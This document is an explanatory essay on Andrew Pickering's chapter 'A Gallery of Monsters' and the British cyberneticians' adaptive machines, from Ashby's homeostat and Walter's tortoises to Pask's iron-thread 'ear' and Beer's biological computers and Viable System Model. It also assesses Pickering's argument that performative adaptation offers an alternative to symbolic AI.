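# Andrew Pickering's essay "A Gallery of Monsters": cybernetics and self-organising machines, 1940 to 1970

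## What the essay is and how Pickering came to write it

"A Gallery of Monsters: Cybernetics and Self-Organization, 1940-1970" is a chapter by Andrew Pickering, a British historian and sociologist of science. It appeared in *Mechanical Bodies, Computational Minds* (MIT Press, 2005), a collection of work by AI researchers and humanities scholars, edited by Stefano Franchi and Güven Güzeldere. The chapter is about cybernetics, the postwar study of control, communication and adaptation in animals and machines. It focuses on self-organisation, in which a system reaches an ordered or stable arrangement through its own interactions, without a designer specifying that arrangement.

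No open copy of the chapter is available, so this account relies on its title and setting, a review of the volume, and the papers, talks and interviews in which Pickering covered the same material. Views taken from those papers, talks and interviews are Pickering's own, but they may not appear in the chapter in the same form.

### Two ideas of what a brain is for

Cybernetics began in wartime engineering. In the United States, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. That work led to a 1943 paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering treats the paper as central to the founding of the field. The basic mechanism was the feedback loop, in which a machine, such as a thermostat, acts, senses the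 result and adjusts what it does next.

In an interview with Davenport (2021), *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering said that Wiener's 1948 definition made cybernetics an amalgam of brain science, feedback engineering, information theory and digital computing. Interdisciplinary meetings at the Macy conferences in America, the Ratio Club in London and the Namur conferences in Belgium held these fields together for a while. Later the fields returned to their separate disciplines.

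Pickering has always been interested in the British branch of cybernetics, which started from the brain and had close ties to psychiatry. For him, its main figures are Ross Ashby, Grey Walter, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask, with Gregory Bateson as a later addition. They were amateurs in the sense that they answered to no department or discipline. In a 2022 interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, he says they all saw the brain as an organ for doing things, and above all for adapting to situations it has never met before.

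Symbolic AI, the dominant approach to artificial intelligence from the late 1950s to the 1980s, instead builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. Programmers wrote facts down as symbols, supplied rules for deriving new facts from old ones, and had the program search for a series of steps that would reach a goal. A robot designed this way first builds an internal description of the room, including where the door and the box are. It then uses the description to work out a route before it moves. The description is a representation, which is an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the system uses to reason or plan about it.

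Pickering calls the alternative "performative". He understands a performative machine or brain by what it does in the world, not by what it knows. For example, people using an unfamiliar hotel shower with no markings on the tap keep turning it until the water feels right. They don't measure the hot and cold supplies, learn how the valve mixes them or calculate the correct angle. They learn almost nothing about the plumbing, and if somebody runs a bath downstairs and changes the temperature, they start turning the tap again.

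Ashby's homeostat, a 1948 electromechanical device that changed its own circuitry at random until it became stable, worked more or less like the bather. Pickering draws the contrast with AI explicitly in *The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering and Nielsen, 2006), a working paper that combines his essay on Beer with an interview by Kristian Hvidtfelt Nielsen of the University of Aarhus. Pickering writes that Ashby meant the homeostat to model a performative brain, rather than the rational, representing brain that symbolic AI later exemplified.

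The distinction is less sharp than the shower example suggests, because a bather remembers which way was hot, and that memory is a small representation. Pickering concedes that Beer used representations too, since his later schemes for managing firms included computer models. He defends Beer on the grounds that Beer wanted managers to keep checking the models against what the firm and its surroundings did, and to revise them whenever the two did not match. The opposition is therefore about whether knowledge or action comes first, and whether a store of knowledge can be detached from the action it is supposed to serve. Pickering is also contrasting cybernetics with one historical kind of AI, since his description fits symbolic programs much better than the trained neural networks that have since displaced them.

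### From quarks to the mangle

By his own account, Pickering drifted into a doctorate in theoretical particle physics because it was the hot subject and he was no good at experiments. He then spent one postdoctoral year at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and another back in Britain. He liked the life less and less, because it was solitary and he could not talk about his work to anyone outside the office. There were also almost no jobs. When he later wrote the history of the field, he found that British universities had offered only one during the ten years of his training, and he knew the man who got it. In 1975 he went on holiday, he thinks to Morocco, and did not go back to physics.

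Pickering's only marketable skill was programming, and the only employers who wanted it were the Ministry of Defence and its contractors. He did not want to work for them. A friend then told him there were jobs in science studies, the social study of how scientists work. This was untrue, but it led him to the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh, where David Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin were developing what they called the Strong Programme in the sociology of scientific knowledge.

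The Strong Programme held that sociologists should explain what scientists believe by social causes. Its proponents especially liked to study scientific controversies. If two camps of competent scientists disagree about nature, they reasoned, the disagreement can't be explained by nature, or by rationality, since both camps presumably have it, so the explanation must be social. In Barnes's version, people adopt the beliefs that suit the interests of the group they belong to. Donald MacKenzie had explained British statistics this way, tying rival formulas to rival social groups.

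Pickering tried this approach on particle physics but, as he told Nielsen, found a small, closed field that outside interests seemed hardly to touch. Its controversies seemed to come from differences in expertise. Physicists who had mastered different techniques used them to build different accounts of the same question, and those accounts conflicted. This was still a social explanation of a sort, but the expertise itself grew and changed as physicists produced the knowledge it was supposed to explain, so Pickering could find nothing fixed and social to serve as the cause. These studies became his first book, *Constructing Quarks* (1984), a history of particle physics.

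He spent most of his later career in the sociology department of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he expanded the observation about expertise into a general theory in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). A mangle is an old machine for wringing laundry between rollers. Pickering uses the word for a process that alternates between "resistance" and "accommodation". Resistance occurs when researchers try something as part of a project and the apparatus does something they did not want. Accommodation is their response, which may be to change the apparatus, the theory or the goal itself. Then they try again. Nobody can say beforehand where the process will stop, and everything in it can change, including the people. He also calls it a "dance of agency", where agency means only doing things that make a difference and does not imply that the apparatus has intentions.

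In *New Ontologies*, a later restatement of his theory, Pickering uses the example of the Mississippi, taking the facts from John McPhee's book *The Control of Nature*. It illustrates the theory better than any laboratory does. Before European settlement, the lower river ran between natural banks about three feet high and occasionally flooded the plain. Settlers built New Orleans and raised the banks to protect it. The river rose too, so they raised the banks again. This continued until the city sat behind earthworks thirty feet high, with cargo ships passing above street level, which no one had planned. The river was also liable to break through into a lower neighbour, the Atchafalaya, and in 1963 the US Army Corps of Engineers had a 250,000-ton sill in place to hold the outflow to around 30 percent. The floods of 1972 and 1973 tore holes the size of football stadiums around it. The original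 works had cost $86 million, and the Corps then added another structure for $300 million.

Pickering concludes from this that the engineers and the river shaped each other over time, with neither determining the result, yet the engineers worked as if they stood outside the river and could fix its course by knowing enough about it. He regards this stance of detachment and control as one tactic among several for living in such a world, and thinks modern people have mistaken it for a description of the world. A sceptic can accept the story of the levees and still reply that the Corps needed better hydrology. Pickering answers that the hydrology was the best of its day and has kept changing. That is a fair point about the past, but it hardly proves that no future model could fix the river's course.

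Pickering departed from his teachers, the Edinburgh sociologists, by including rivers and apparatus in his explanations. They treated the social as the cause, while the French sociologist Bruno Latour and his colleagues treated it as one more thing that science and technology transform. The two sides attacked each other in *Science as Practice and Culture*, a volume Pickering edited in 1992, and he found himself moving towards Latour's position.

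### Why the cyberneticians

In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk to the Cybernetics Society, Pickering (2025) recalls that in the late 1990s he "somehow got the idea" that cybernetics was a radically different kind of science from physics. In his early reading, he quickly tired of thermostats and steam-engine governors, got no joy out of Wiener, and found the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch baffling. Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and later Bateson drew him in.

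For some time Pickering could not say why the cyberneticians interested him. He gave a talk about three of them to whoever invited him, and remembers ending the first version by telling the audience that he did not know why he was talking about this. Before the last version, at Virginia Tech, he worked out the reason. "They were me, in a sense, and I was them," he told Nielsen. He saw the homeostat as a little engineering model of the world he had described in *The Mangle of Practice*. It reconfigured itself after each disturbance until it and its surroundings settled, and it did so without any internal picture of those surroundings.

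Beer supplied the philosophy, or the nearest thing to it. In 1959 he had argued that some systems, including the brain, the firm and the economy, are "exceedingly complex" and in principle unknowable, so they can still surprise people however much data they gather. Pickering calls this view of what the world is like an ontology of unknowability. Beer joked that most enterprises drive flat out with their eyes on the rear-view mirror. If he is right about unknowability, gathering information about the past prepares them poorly for the future, and they need to be able to adapt as things happen.

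Pickering saw that agreeing with the cyberneticians was a weak reason to spend a decade studying them. He decided that they differed from him because he had written a book, a representation arguing against the primacy of representation, whereas they had built machines and carried out projects in management, psychiatry and art that did something in the world. He had met a similar gap between ideas and practice in philosophy. Colleagues at MIT had set him reading the American pragmatist William James in 1985, and James became his hero, but James left him asking how anyone should then behave. In The Santiago Boys interview, he presents cybernetics as a practical answer.

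All of this makes the history hard to separate from Pickering's own ideas. In the 2003 conversation with Nielsen, he complained that Bloor saw himself when he read Latour, and added that you always see yourself. The remark applies at least as well to Pickering, who saw the ideas of his own book in an electromechanical device of 1948. He came close to saying so in the 2025 talk, where he calls the search for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings a mistake, says that "in retrospect, I made up my own story" of what they shared, and notes that none of them ever used the word "ontology". The machines and Beer's claim about exceedingly complex systems are documented, but the idea that the machines all express one view of the world is Pickering's interpretation, which he still thinks is a good one.

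Pickering also had a political motive. Speaking in April 2003, weeks into the Iraq war, he linked a science of representation with a politics of domination, and hoped that people who took unpredictability seriously would treat each other and nature more experimentally. His questioner at Aarhus objected that warfare could be described in the same terms, and that the outlook might also serve domination. Pickering agreed and gave an example, a US Department of Defense website on "netcentric warfare" that a former student had just sent him. He said there was "nothing magically good" about the ontology, and that Beer's work showed only that people could also put it to democratic use.

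### The companion papers

"A Gallery of Monsters" is one of several related pieces Pickering wrote in these years. The first to appear in a journal was "Cybernetics and the Mangle: Ashby, Beer and Pask", published in *Social Studies of Science* in 2002. It grew out of the travelling talk and set out the similarities between his theory and the homeostat. Pickering concluded that there is a "mangleish" style of engineering, and that Beer and Pask had carried it into management, the arts, politics and spirituality. He thought that theory in science studies could also be put into practice.

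Pickering wrote a separate paper on Grey Walter, "The Tortoise against Modernity", named after the small robots Walter built. It appeared in *Conference Experimental Cultures* (2002), a preprint of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, from a December 2001 meeting on science, art and technology. In 2003 Pickering also gave separate talks in Britain on Ashby, on Pask, and on cybernetics and madness. A grant from the US National Science Foundation supported the project in 2002 and 2003, and he spent that time back in the Edinburgh unit, where he saw Bloor every day. The project resulted in a book, *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010).

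"The Science of the Unknowable" started as a conference paper in Philadelphia in November 2002. Pickering enlarged it for Aarhus the following April, a version dated 2004 also circulates, and the Aarhus centre printed its text in 2006. In a footnote there, Pickering lists "A Gallery of Monsters" among the studies deriving from his project on the British cyberneticians, as forthcoming in a volume then titled *Constructions of the Mind*. The three published companions all have the names of individual cyberneticians in their titles. The chapter's title instead has a phenomenon and a span of thirty years, which suggests that Pickering was attempting a survey.

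## The machines of 1948 to the early 1960s

Pickering's interpretation of cybernetics depends on a few machines, so it matters what each one did, where its builder got stuck and how good the records are. His wider project on the British cyberneticians covers the homeostat, Walter's tortoises, Beer's simulated factory and Pask's devices, but the essay may not discuss all of them.

### The homeostat

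Ross Ashby, who worked in psychiatric research, built the homeostat in his spare time. He wanted to explain how a nervous system comes to behave sensibly without anyone arranging it in advance. His usual example was a kitten that behaves chaotically when it first meets a fire and later learns to deal with it.

The machine had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carried a wire needle that dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it. The needle picked up a different voltage at each position, and a valve converted this into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each unit sent its current to the other three, where it ran through coils that turned their magnets. Moving one magnet therefore moved the others, which in turn affected the first.

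Whether the magnets settled down depended on the strength and direction of each connection. With some combinations they drifted to the centre and returned there when pushed, but with others they swung outwards faster and faster.

Ashby went beyond ordinary feedback by adding a relay to each unit. The relay closed when the unit's magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre, the limit he had set on the current. It then drove a stepping switch, a part used in telephone exchanges, and each step gave the unit's connections new values. Ashby had taken the values for the switch's 25 positions from a published table of random numbers. If the magnet was still beyond the limit two or three seconds later, the switch stepped again. Once a setting brought the magnet back, the relay opened and the switch stayed where it was. Four units with 25 settings each gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

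Ashby called this ultrastability, the ability to regain stability after a disturbance by changing one's own internal settings. He compared it with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in the same position would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trip the relay, and the switch would step until it reached a setting that levelled the plane. (Ashby did not fly one.)

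Ashby tested the homeostat on the bench and published the traces. In one test he reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting happened to work. He reversed it again, and the switch went through three bad settings before stopping at the fourth. He also tried complications he had not thought of until the machine was finished, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The homeostat became unstable and stepped through settings until it reached ones that worked with the fibre on. When he took the fibre off, those settings no longer worked.

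The press was enthusiastic about Ashby's homeostat. Pickering opens *The Cybernetic Brain* with the *Daily Herald*, which on its front page of 13 December 1948 called the "clicking brain" cleverer than man's. Grey Walter was less impressed, and named it *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, because all its activity went into getting back to rest. It also kept no memory of earlier adaptations, so if it adapted to one set of conditions and then to another, it had to start again from nothing when the first set came back.

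### Requisite variety and the cost of random search

In the 1950s Ashby worked out a general limit on controllers, the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can take. A controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require. Suppose there are 100 possible disturbances, and under any one response each leads to a different result. A controller with 25 responses cannot reduce the number of results below 100/25 = 4. To hold the system at a single result, it needs 100 responses. Pickering applies the law to the homeostat by counting 25 states for each unit. One unit could cope with another with 25 states, but might fail against one with 50.

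The law gives only a minimum. A machine that has the right setting may still take far too long to find it, and this was the homeostat's real weakness. If a system has 20 parts, each with an independent one in two chance of being right on any trial, and all 20 must be right on the same trial, it needs 2²⁰ trials on average, or about a million. If the parts instead settle one after another, and each keeps its setting once it is right, the system needs only 40 trials on average, two for each part. At the homeostat's rate of about one trial every three seconds, the first search would take about five weeks and the second about two minutes.

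Ashby did the same calculation for a thousand variables at one trial a second and got about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries for the joint search. He concluded that a brain could not be a very large homeostat. It had to consist of parts that could settle separately some of the time and still act together when necessary. *Sketches of Another Future* (Pickering, 2010) recounts how Ashby's attempt to build such a system, DAMS (the "dispersive and multistable system"), failed in the 1950s, after he had written in 1948 that making a synthetic brain now required "little more than time and labour".

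He also came to think that good controllers need models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means roughly that its states correspond to the system's states. They also applied the result to the living brain. This is awkward for Pickering, who treats the homeostat as the emblem of adaptation without representation. It does not refute him, because the homeostat was neither the best possible regulator nor the simplest, and because "model" here means much less than a symbolic program's description of a room. The homeostat's settings compensated for the glass fibre after that test, and one can call this a model, but the machine did not use it to decide how to act.

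### Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain, built two small three-wheeled robots with domed shells, called tortoises, in 1948 and 1949. They moved around a real floor with furniture on it, whereas the homeostat sat on a bench and its surroundings were other homeostats.

Each tortoise had two sensors, two valves and two motors. One motor drove the front wheel and the other steered it. A photocell sat on the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. In the dark the steering motor ran continuously, so the wheel and photocell swept round and the tortoise wandered in loops. When the photocell detected moderate light from a lamp, the valves cut off the steering motor and the tortoise headed roughly for the lamp, correcting its course whenever it lost the beam. Close to the lamp, the light was strong enough to turn the steering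 motor back on, and the tortoise veered away.

The second sensor was a switch that closed when the shell hit something. The closed switch connected the output of the two-valve amplifier back to its input, turning it into an oscillator. The motors then alternated between pushing and turning, so the tortoise butted and shuffled round the obstacle, ignoring light until it had got past. A low battery made the circuit less sensitive, so a bright lamp no longer repelled the tortoise. Walter put such a lamp in a hutch with a charger.

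The tortoises' circuit contained no map of the room, and its two valves could hardly have held one. Pickering's claim in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* (2008) that the tortoises navigated without representing their environments at all is therefore well supported. Bird and Di Paolo caution in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that a few simple mechanisms in a complicated room can give the illusion of decision-making and other sophisticated mental feats. Walter's machines are good evidence that lifelike behaviour needs very little machinery, a principle the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks later used to build robots. They are weaker evidence about brains, which may produce similar behaviour in other ways.

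The basic tortoise did not learn, since its responses stayed as Walter had wired them. He later added a circuit that learned to treat one signal as a sign of another after repeated pairings. He could, in his terms, drive a tortoise mad by training it to make contradictory responses and then triggering both. He "cured" it with procedures he likened to the shock treatment, sleep therapy and lobotomy used in psychiatry at the time.

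### Musicolour and SAKI

Gordon Pask, who was younger than Ashby and Walter, presented adaptive machines to paying customers. His Musicolour machine turned live music into a light show. He first built it in 1953 and developed it over four years with the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood and others. Bird and Di Paolo have reconstructed how it worked, largely from an account Pask published in 1971.

A microphone fed the music to as many as eight filters, each of which picked out one feature, such as a band of pitch or the sharpness of the attack. Each filter's output went to a threshold device that passed a signal only when the sound rose above its recent average, so a musician who held one note soon got no response. The signals that passed brightened the lights. Each filter had eight possible settings, and its setting turned a wheel of patterns or colours to determine which pattern the lights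 threw. The machine chose new settings based on how the filter's output compared with that of the other filters and how long a setting had gone unused. Repetitive playing therefore made it change its settings in search of variety, which Pask described as getting bored. In silence it grew more and more sensitive to any sound.

Performers found that they could train the machine. They could strengthen a link they liked, such as one between high notes and a certain pattern, and once the partnership had settled, it survived a fair amount of interference. Pickering writes that the shifting settings made it impossible to gain a "cognitive overview" of how sounds produced lights. Bird and Di Paolo's account differs a little. They report that performers became familiar with the way the machine chose its values and used this to build up patterns over time. The performers evidently learned something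 about how the machine worked, though they may not have been able to write down its rules. The evidence is mostly Pask's, and he called his own studies of the performers "rough and ready".

Musicolour toured the north of England with two vans and a crew of five. In 1955 it shared a London stage with marionettes, but after a week of technical trouble the stage manager left and the show closed. Musicolour then did well for a year at Churchill's, a small London nightclub, where people danced to it. At the Locarno in Streatham, a ballroom for several thousand, the dancers had too much else to look at, and the machine became, in Pask's words, "another fancy lighting effect". He shelved it in 1957.

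By then Pask was also working on SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, which taught people to use a key punch, the machine that made the holes in data cards. It timed the trainee's answers and stored the results as charges on a row of capacitors, one for each item in the exercise. A quick correct answer left a high charge. Each charge set how long the trainee would get for that item next time and how brightly a cue light would show the right key. The cue faded as the trainee improved and brightened again if mistakes returned.

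After 1961 a company sold or leased fifty SAKI machines, and Pask later estimated that SAKI cut training time by between 30 and 50 percent. The charges stood for the trainee's skill and SAKI used them to set the next exercise, so by any ordinary definition they were a representation. Bird and Di Paolo call them a model. SAKI was still close to Pickering's idea of cybernetics because it rebuilt this model with every keystroke and used it only for the lesson.

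### A steel mill in need of a brain

Stafford Beer ran a department of more than seventy people doing operational research and cybernetics for United Steel in Sheffield. In the 1950s engineers were excited about the automatic factory, in which machines would control other machines with no workers present. Beer compared it to a dog whose spinal cord a surgeon has cut below the brain. The dog still has reflexes but can't adapt, and the automatic factory likewise wouldn't survive a sharp change in the market.

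At a symposium on self-organisation in Illinois in June 1960, Beer presented a design with three parts. The T-machine would take in figures about the firm and its market and reduce them to a meaningful pattern. The V-machine would do the reverse, turning decisions into orders for buying, production and sales. The U-machine, the brain, sat between them and was to be a homeostat of some kind. Beer wanted the firm and its market to behave like two connected homeostats, each of which can veto the other's state by pushing it out of bounds. The vetoes stop only when both reach a state they can stay in together.

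Beer had already tried out part of this at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods, as Pickering describes in *The Cybernetic Brain*. Staff collected nineteen series of data, from tons of steel bought to tons requested, and combined them into twelve variables, six about the company and six about its surroundings. These depended on ratios of expected to actual performance. Beer also weighted his forecasts by the accuracy of earlier ones, to correct for errors with unknown causes. Clerks calculated the twelve values every day, and the results were displayed on boards in an operations room.

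The managers then looked at the boards and decided what to do, filling the role of the U-machine themselves. Templeborough showed that a firm could reduce its own figures to a daily summary, which was impressive in 1960. It could not show that an artificial brain could run a mill, because it didn't have one. Beer had not even settled which quantity the brain would have to keep within limits.

### Daphnia, Euglena and a pond

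Beer looked to biological computers for the missing part. These were living or chemical systems that would do the work of a controller more or less as he found or grew them. Nature was already full of systems that adapted, so he wanted to use one rather than design one. Electronic computers were very expensive, and he also objected to them on principle, because an engineer has to specify them in every detail. "We have got to design the damn thing," he complained at the symposium. Beer thought this restricted a computer's variety, when the law of requisite variety called for as much as possible.

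Beer's first success was with children, probably his own. In 1956 he devised a game in which coloured lights guided their moves and they solved simultaneous equations without knowing it. He next considered mice, with cheese as the reward. Bird and Di Paolo write that he tried this, but Pickering treats it as a thought experiment, and Beer reported in 1962 that nobody had built any actual machines for his animal schemes.

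Beer experimented with *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean. He mixed iron filings with the dead leaves in their tank, and the animals ate enough iron to respond to a magnet. Electromagnets could then provide the input, and changes in the electrical properties of the tank would serve as the output. But the *Daphnia* did not eat all the filings. The water slowly filled with tiny magnets, and whatever organisation had begun to form in the colony collapsed.

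Beer moved on to *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that swim towards light, or away from it if it is too strong. He shone a lamp into a tank holding millions of them and used a photocell to measure how much light came through. This avoided the filings, but the cultures were hard to maintain and the *Euglena* had what he called a "distressing tendency to lie doggo". When he failed to isolate a livelier strain, a colleague suggested that a single species might be unstable on its own and that he should use a whole pond. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey, including a leech, and fitted it with lamps and photocells. In 1962 he reported that he tinkered with it occasionally in the middle of the night. Its signals were too ambiguous to control anything.

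Pickering calls biological computing the "craziest and most visionary project" he has met in the history of technology, and another of his papers, *Beyond design* (2008), presents it as an example of engineering that does not try to dominate nature through knowledge. He thinks the principle was sound and attributes the project's failure to practical trouble with the coupling. But the coupling was most of the problem. A homeostat changes its settings when its current passes a limit because Ashby wired a relay to do that. A pond adapts to keep its own inhabitants going, and a fall in steel orders does not disturb them. Someone would have had to make trouble at the mill cause trouble in the pond, which would have required knowing a good deal about ponds. High variety is necessary under Ashby's law, but it does not make a system respond to the mill's problems.

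### The ear in the dish

Pask got further with chemistry. He put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of metallic iron grew between the electrodes, along the paths where most current flowed. Iron conducts better than the solution, so a thread drew more current as it formed and kept growing. The total current was limited, so the threads competed for it, and those that carried none dissolved back into the acid.

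The dish had a sort of memory. If Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly replaced the old one, and when he restored the original current, the old network tended to grow back. The longer the old network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it returned. The homeostat could not do this, because it kept no trace of earlier settings.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer were discussing whether the threads could cope with something nobody had prepared them for. They cut pieces out of some threads and watched the gaps travel from one electrode to the other and vanish. Then they tried sound. They hung a microphone from an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and gave the dish more current when its electrical response was what they wanted. The extra current increased growth, which favoured structures that happened to respond to sound.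 "It's growing an ear," Pask said. In later experiments he reported a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with further training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Other networks responded to magnetism or acidity.

If this is right, the dish developed its own sensor through training, which none of the other machines could do. Ashby had fixed what each homeostat could sense, as Walter had for the tortoises, and Musicolour could detect sound only through the microphone Pask had given it. Pask and Beer still decided that the dish should respond to sound, and they supplied the reward, but they did not specify the structure that would detect the sound.

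The evidence for it is much thinner than for the homeostat. The story of that night comes from a memoir Beer published in 2001, more than forty years later, and he could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Pask described the tone experiments in a paper for a 1958 symposium at the National Physical Laboratory and continued the work at the University of Illinois. But Bird and Di Paolo lack clear details of the experiments and know of no independent replication.

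They do point to a loosely similar case from around 2001, when the engineer Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to rewire a board of electronic components, keeping the circuits that scored best. He wanted an oscillator, but one of the highest-scoring circuits was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Layzell's board shows that selection can produce a sensor its builder did not plan, which makes Pask's ear easier to believe in. But iron threads in acid are a very different material, and the evidence for the ear is still the word of the two men who grew it.

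## The essay's argument and its place in the 2005 volume

### What the monsters probably are

Pickering lists the chapter in *The Science of the Unknowable* without explaining its title, and John Sutton of Macquarie University does not explain it in his 2006 review of the volume. Any reading of "monsters" is therefore an inference. Most likely, the monsters are the cyberneticians' machines, and they are called that because they mix things people usually keep apart, as a centaur mixes man and horse.

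Beer's plan to put a pond in charge of a steel mill is the clearest case. Pickering thinks Beer really had in mind something like the human spinal cord and brain. Pickering pictures the mill's controller as an unconscious human body floating in a vat of nutrients, with electronics tapping its reflexes, though Beer never proposed this. He calls it a "horrible image" but says it helps him appreciate how far Beer was from conventional information systems.

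Pickering is more cheerful about such mixtures in his 2008 paper on brains, selves and spirituality. He writes that the tortoises and homeostats eliminated the difference between humans on one side and animals, machines and brute matter on the other, and that this is what he likes about cybernetics.

Donna Haraway, who also worked in science studies, had used the word "monsters" hopefully in *The Promises of Monsters* (1992), an essay on what counts as nature. In his 2025 talk, Pickering names Haraway and Latour as the leading figures in science studies and says his own politics follow Haraway's lead. His title may echo hers, but no known evidence connects the two. "Gallery" also suggests a plainer meaning, a show of curiosities, which would suit a chapter that grew out of the same project as a talk Pickering remembered as mainly entertaining.

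If "monsters" refers to mixtures, the title is already part of the argument, because a pond that manages a mill looks monstrous only to someone who divides the world into mind and matter and assumes that only minds can manage things.

### The argument in four steps

The papers Pickering wrote around the chapter contain an argument that runs as follows. The chapter itself may word it or order it differently.

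1. Some systems cannot be fully known. This is the ontology of unknowability, which Pickering draws from Beer. Conventional information science, Pickering writes, also admits that there are unknown things, but only as territory it has yet to conquer. On Beer's view some of that territory will never fall. In the 2025 talk Pickering contrasts this with the knowable world of physics, made of things like quarks and black holes.

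2. Acting among such systems calls for adaptation more than for stored knowledge. In the same paper on Beer, Pickering concludes that an organisation needs an information system geared directly to action. Nobody need care exactly what information flows through it, as long as the result keeps adapting the organisation to its surroundings.

3. The cyberneticians built machines that adapted in this way. Pickering's main exhibit is the homeostat. He calls it the emblem of an unknowable world, as the orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, was the emblem of a knowable one. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper on computing modelled on living things, describes the device in similar terms: the parts that do the selecting have no knowledge of the processes they control.

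4. The history of machine intelligence therefore has a line distinct from symbolic AI. The paper on Beer supports this with its contrast between the performative brain and the representing one. In *Beyond design*, Pickering goes further and describes two paradigms in the history of science and technology. One is the Modern paradigm, which the philosopher Martin Heidegger despised. The other is cybernetic and "nonModern", and Pickering thinks Heidegger might have approved of it.

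Other readers have found much the same argument in Pickering's later book, *The Cybernetic Brain*. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises it as an account of people who thought that systems could not be known through representation and proposed to engage with them through experiment and adaptation.

### The unknown and the unknowable

The homeostat coped with surroundings that were unknown to it but not unknowable. They consisted of other units with 25 settings each, and Ashby, who had the circuit diagram, could have listed every combination. The homeostat's ability to cope without such a list is impressive, but it would have coped equally well in a perfectly law-like world, so it does not support Beer's claim that brains, firms and economies are unknowable in principle. For that claim, Pickering relies on Beer's own argument and on cases such as the Mississippi,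 where the best knowledge of the day fell short.

Pickering also exaggerates what the homeostat could do. In the paper on Beer, he writes that it would eventually return to equilibrium whatever anyone did to it, but soon afterwards he explains that it might fail when connected to a homeostat with twice as many states. The second statement is correct, and it is a problem for the argument. Applying Ashby's law means comparing the controller's responses with the disturbances it will meet, but nobody can count those disturbances in advance if the world can always produce a new one. When none of its settings can handle a disturbance, a homeostat is no more useful than a database with no relevant entry.

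*Mortal Computation* describes a later extension of the homeostat with a memory that steered its search towards settings that had worked before. This machine stabilised faster and gained some ability to anticipate. Ashby's original could react only after its current had passed the limit, which may be too late for an animal whose temperature has left the safe range or a firm that has run out of cash.

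Pickering does not reject representation outright. When a questioner at Aarhus pointed out that Pickering was himself representing performance in words, he replied that he would be "a total idiot" to write books calling for an end to representation. He objected to treating representation as a self-enclosed activity, to be understood apart from what people do with it. This position is much easier to defend, but it makes the contrast between cybernetics and symbolic AI a matter of emphasis, since the people who built planning robots also wanted them to act.

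### Who chose the variable

Ashby gave the homeostat a purpose but no model of the world. He built it to imitate the way an animal keeps what he called its essential variables, such as blood temperature, within limits. Evolution settled which variables matter in the animal, but Ashby himself chose the current as the machine's essential variable and fixed its limit.

In the interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering says that the homeostat's organisation comes from within, because the device finds a suitable configuration without anyone programming it. The device did find the configuration itself, but the test of whether a configuration was suitable came from outside.

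The objection does not refute Pickering's main claim about the machine, because a limit on a current does not describe the machine's surroundings. It does show that even a machine for coping with the unknown depends on somebody knowing what has to stay constant. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* rightly notes that the homeostat sought viability, not the best possible result. But viability means staying within limits, and people disagree about what those limits should be for a firm or a country. For example, a steel mill can protect its profits by cutting the wages its workers live on.

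Beer took this problem seriously, and his answer belongs to the scheme he developed after giving up on ponds.

### The Viable System Model

Beer published the Viable System Model in *Brain of the Firm* in 1972, two years after the period in the chapter's title ends, so the model is a test of Pickering's wider argument and may not appear in the chapter at all. Beer had dropped the idea of a factory without people and now wanted human managers at the points in the flow of information where he would once have put a pond or trained mice. He modelled that flow on the human nervous system. Pickering describes the result as a cyborg brain with human brains lodged inside it, and calls this another weird image.

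The model has five levels:

- System One consists of the firm's operating divisions, which correspond to limbs and organs and run themselves most of the time.
- System Two connects the divisions and damps down conflicts between them.
- System Three uses models of production to react to fluctuations, for example by moving resources from one division to another.
- System Four is an operations room where managers see information from inside and outside the firm and consult computer programs about the likely effects of large decisions.
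- System Five is the most senior management. It and System Four settle the firm's future by vetoing each other's proposals until they reach one both can accept, as two connected homeostats would.

Each division in System One contains the same five levels on a smaller scale, and so do its own divisions.

Beer had one chance to build a complete system from scratch, when he worked for Salvador Allende's socialist government from 1971 to 1973 on Project Cybersyn, a control system for the Chilean economy. His team linked much of the country's industry by telex to a single computer in Santiago. One set of programs, Cyberstride, filtered the incoming data, and another, CHECO, simulated the whole economy. General Pinochet's coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before it was fully working.

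Beer thought the people affected should decide what must stay constant, and should go on deciding it. He proposed to give Chileans "algedometers", dials on which they would show how pleased or displeased they were. When a politician spoke on television, a giant dial beside them would show the combined result. Viewers would see it, see that the politician could see it too, and respond to whatever the politician did next. Pickering admires this as a practical device for democracy, since most political theory he knows only recommends more democracy. Somebody would still have had to decide to measure pleasure on a single scale. Pickering also accepts that Beer's two-way connections could easily become a one-way chain of command, and reports that some factions in Chile hoped to run Cybersyn that way after the coup.

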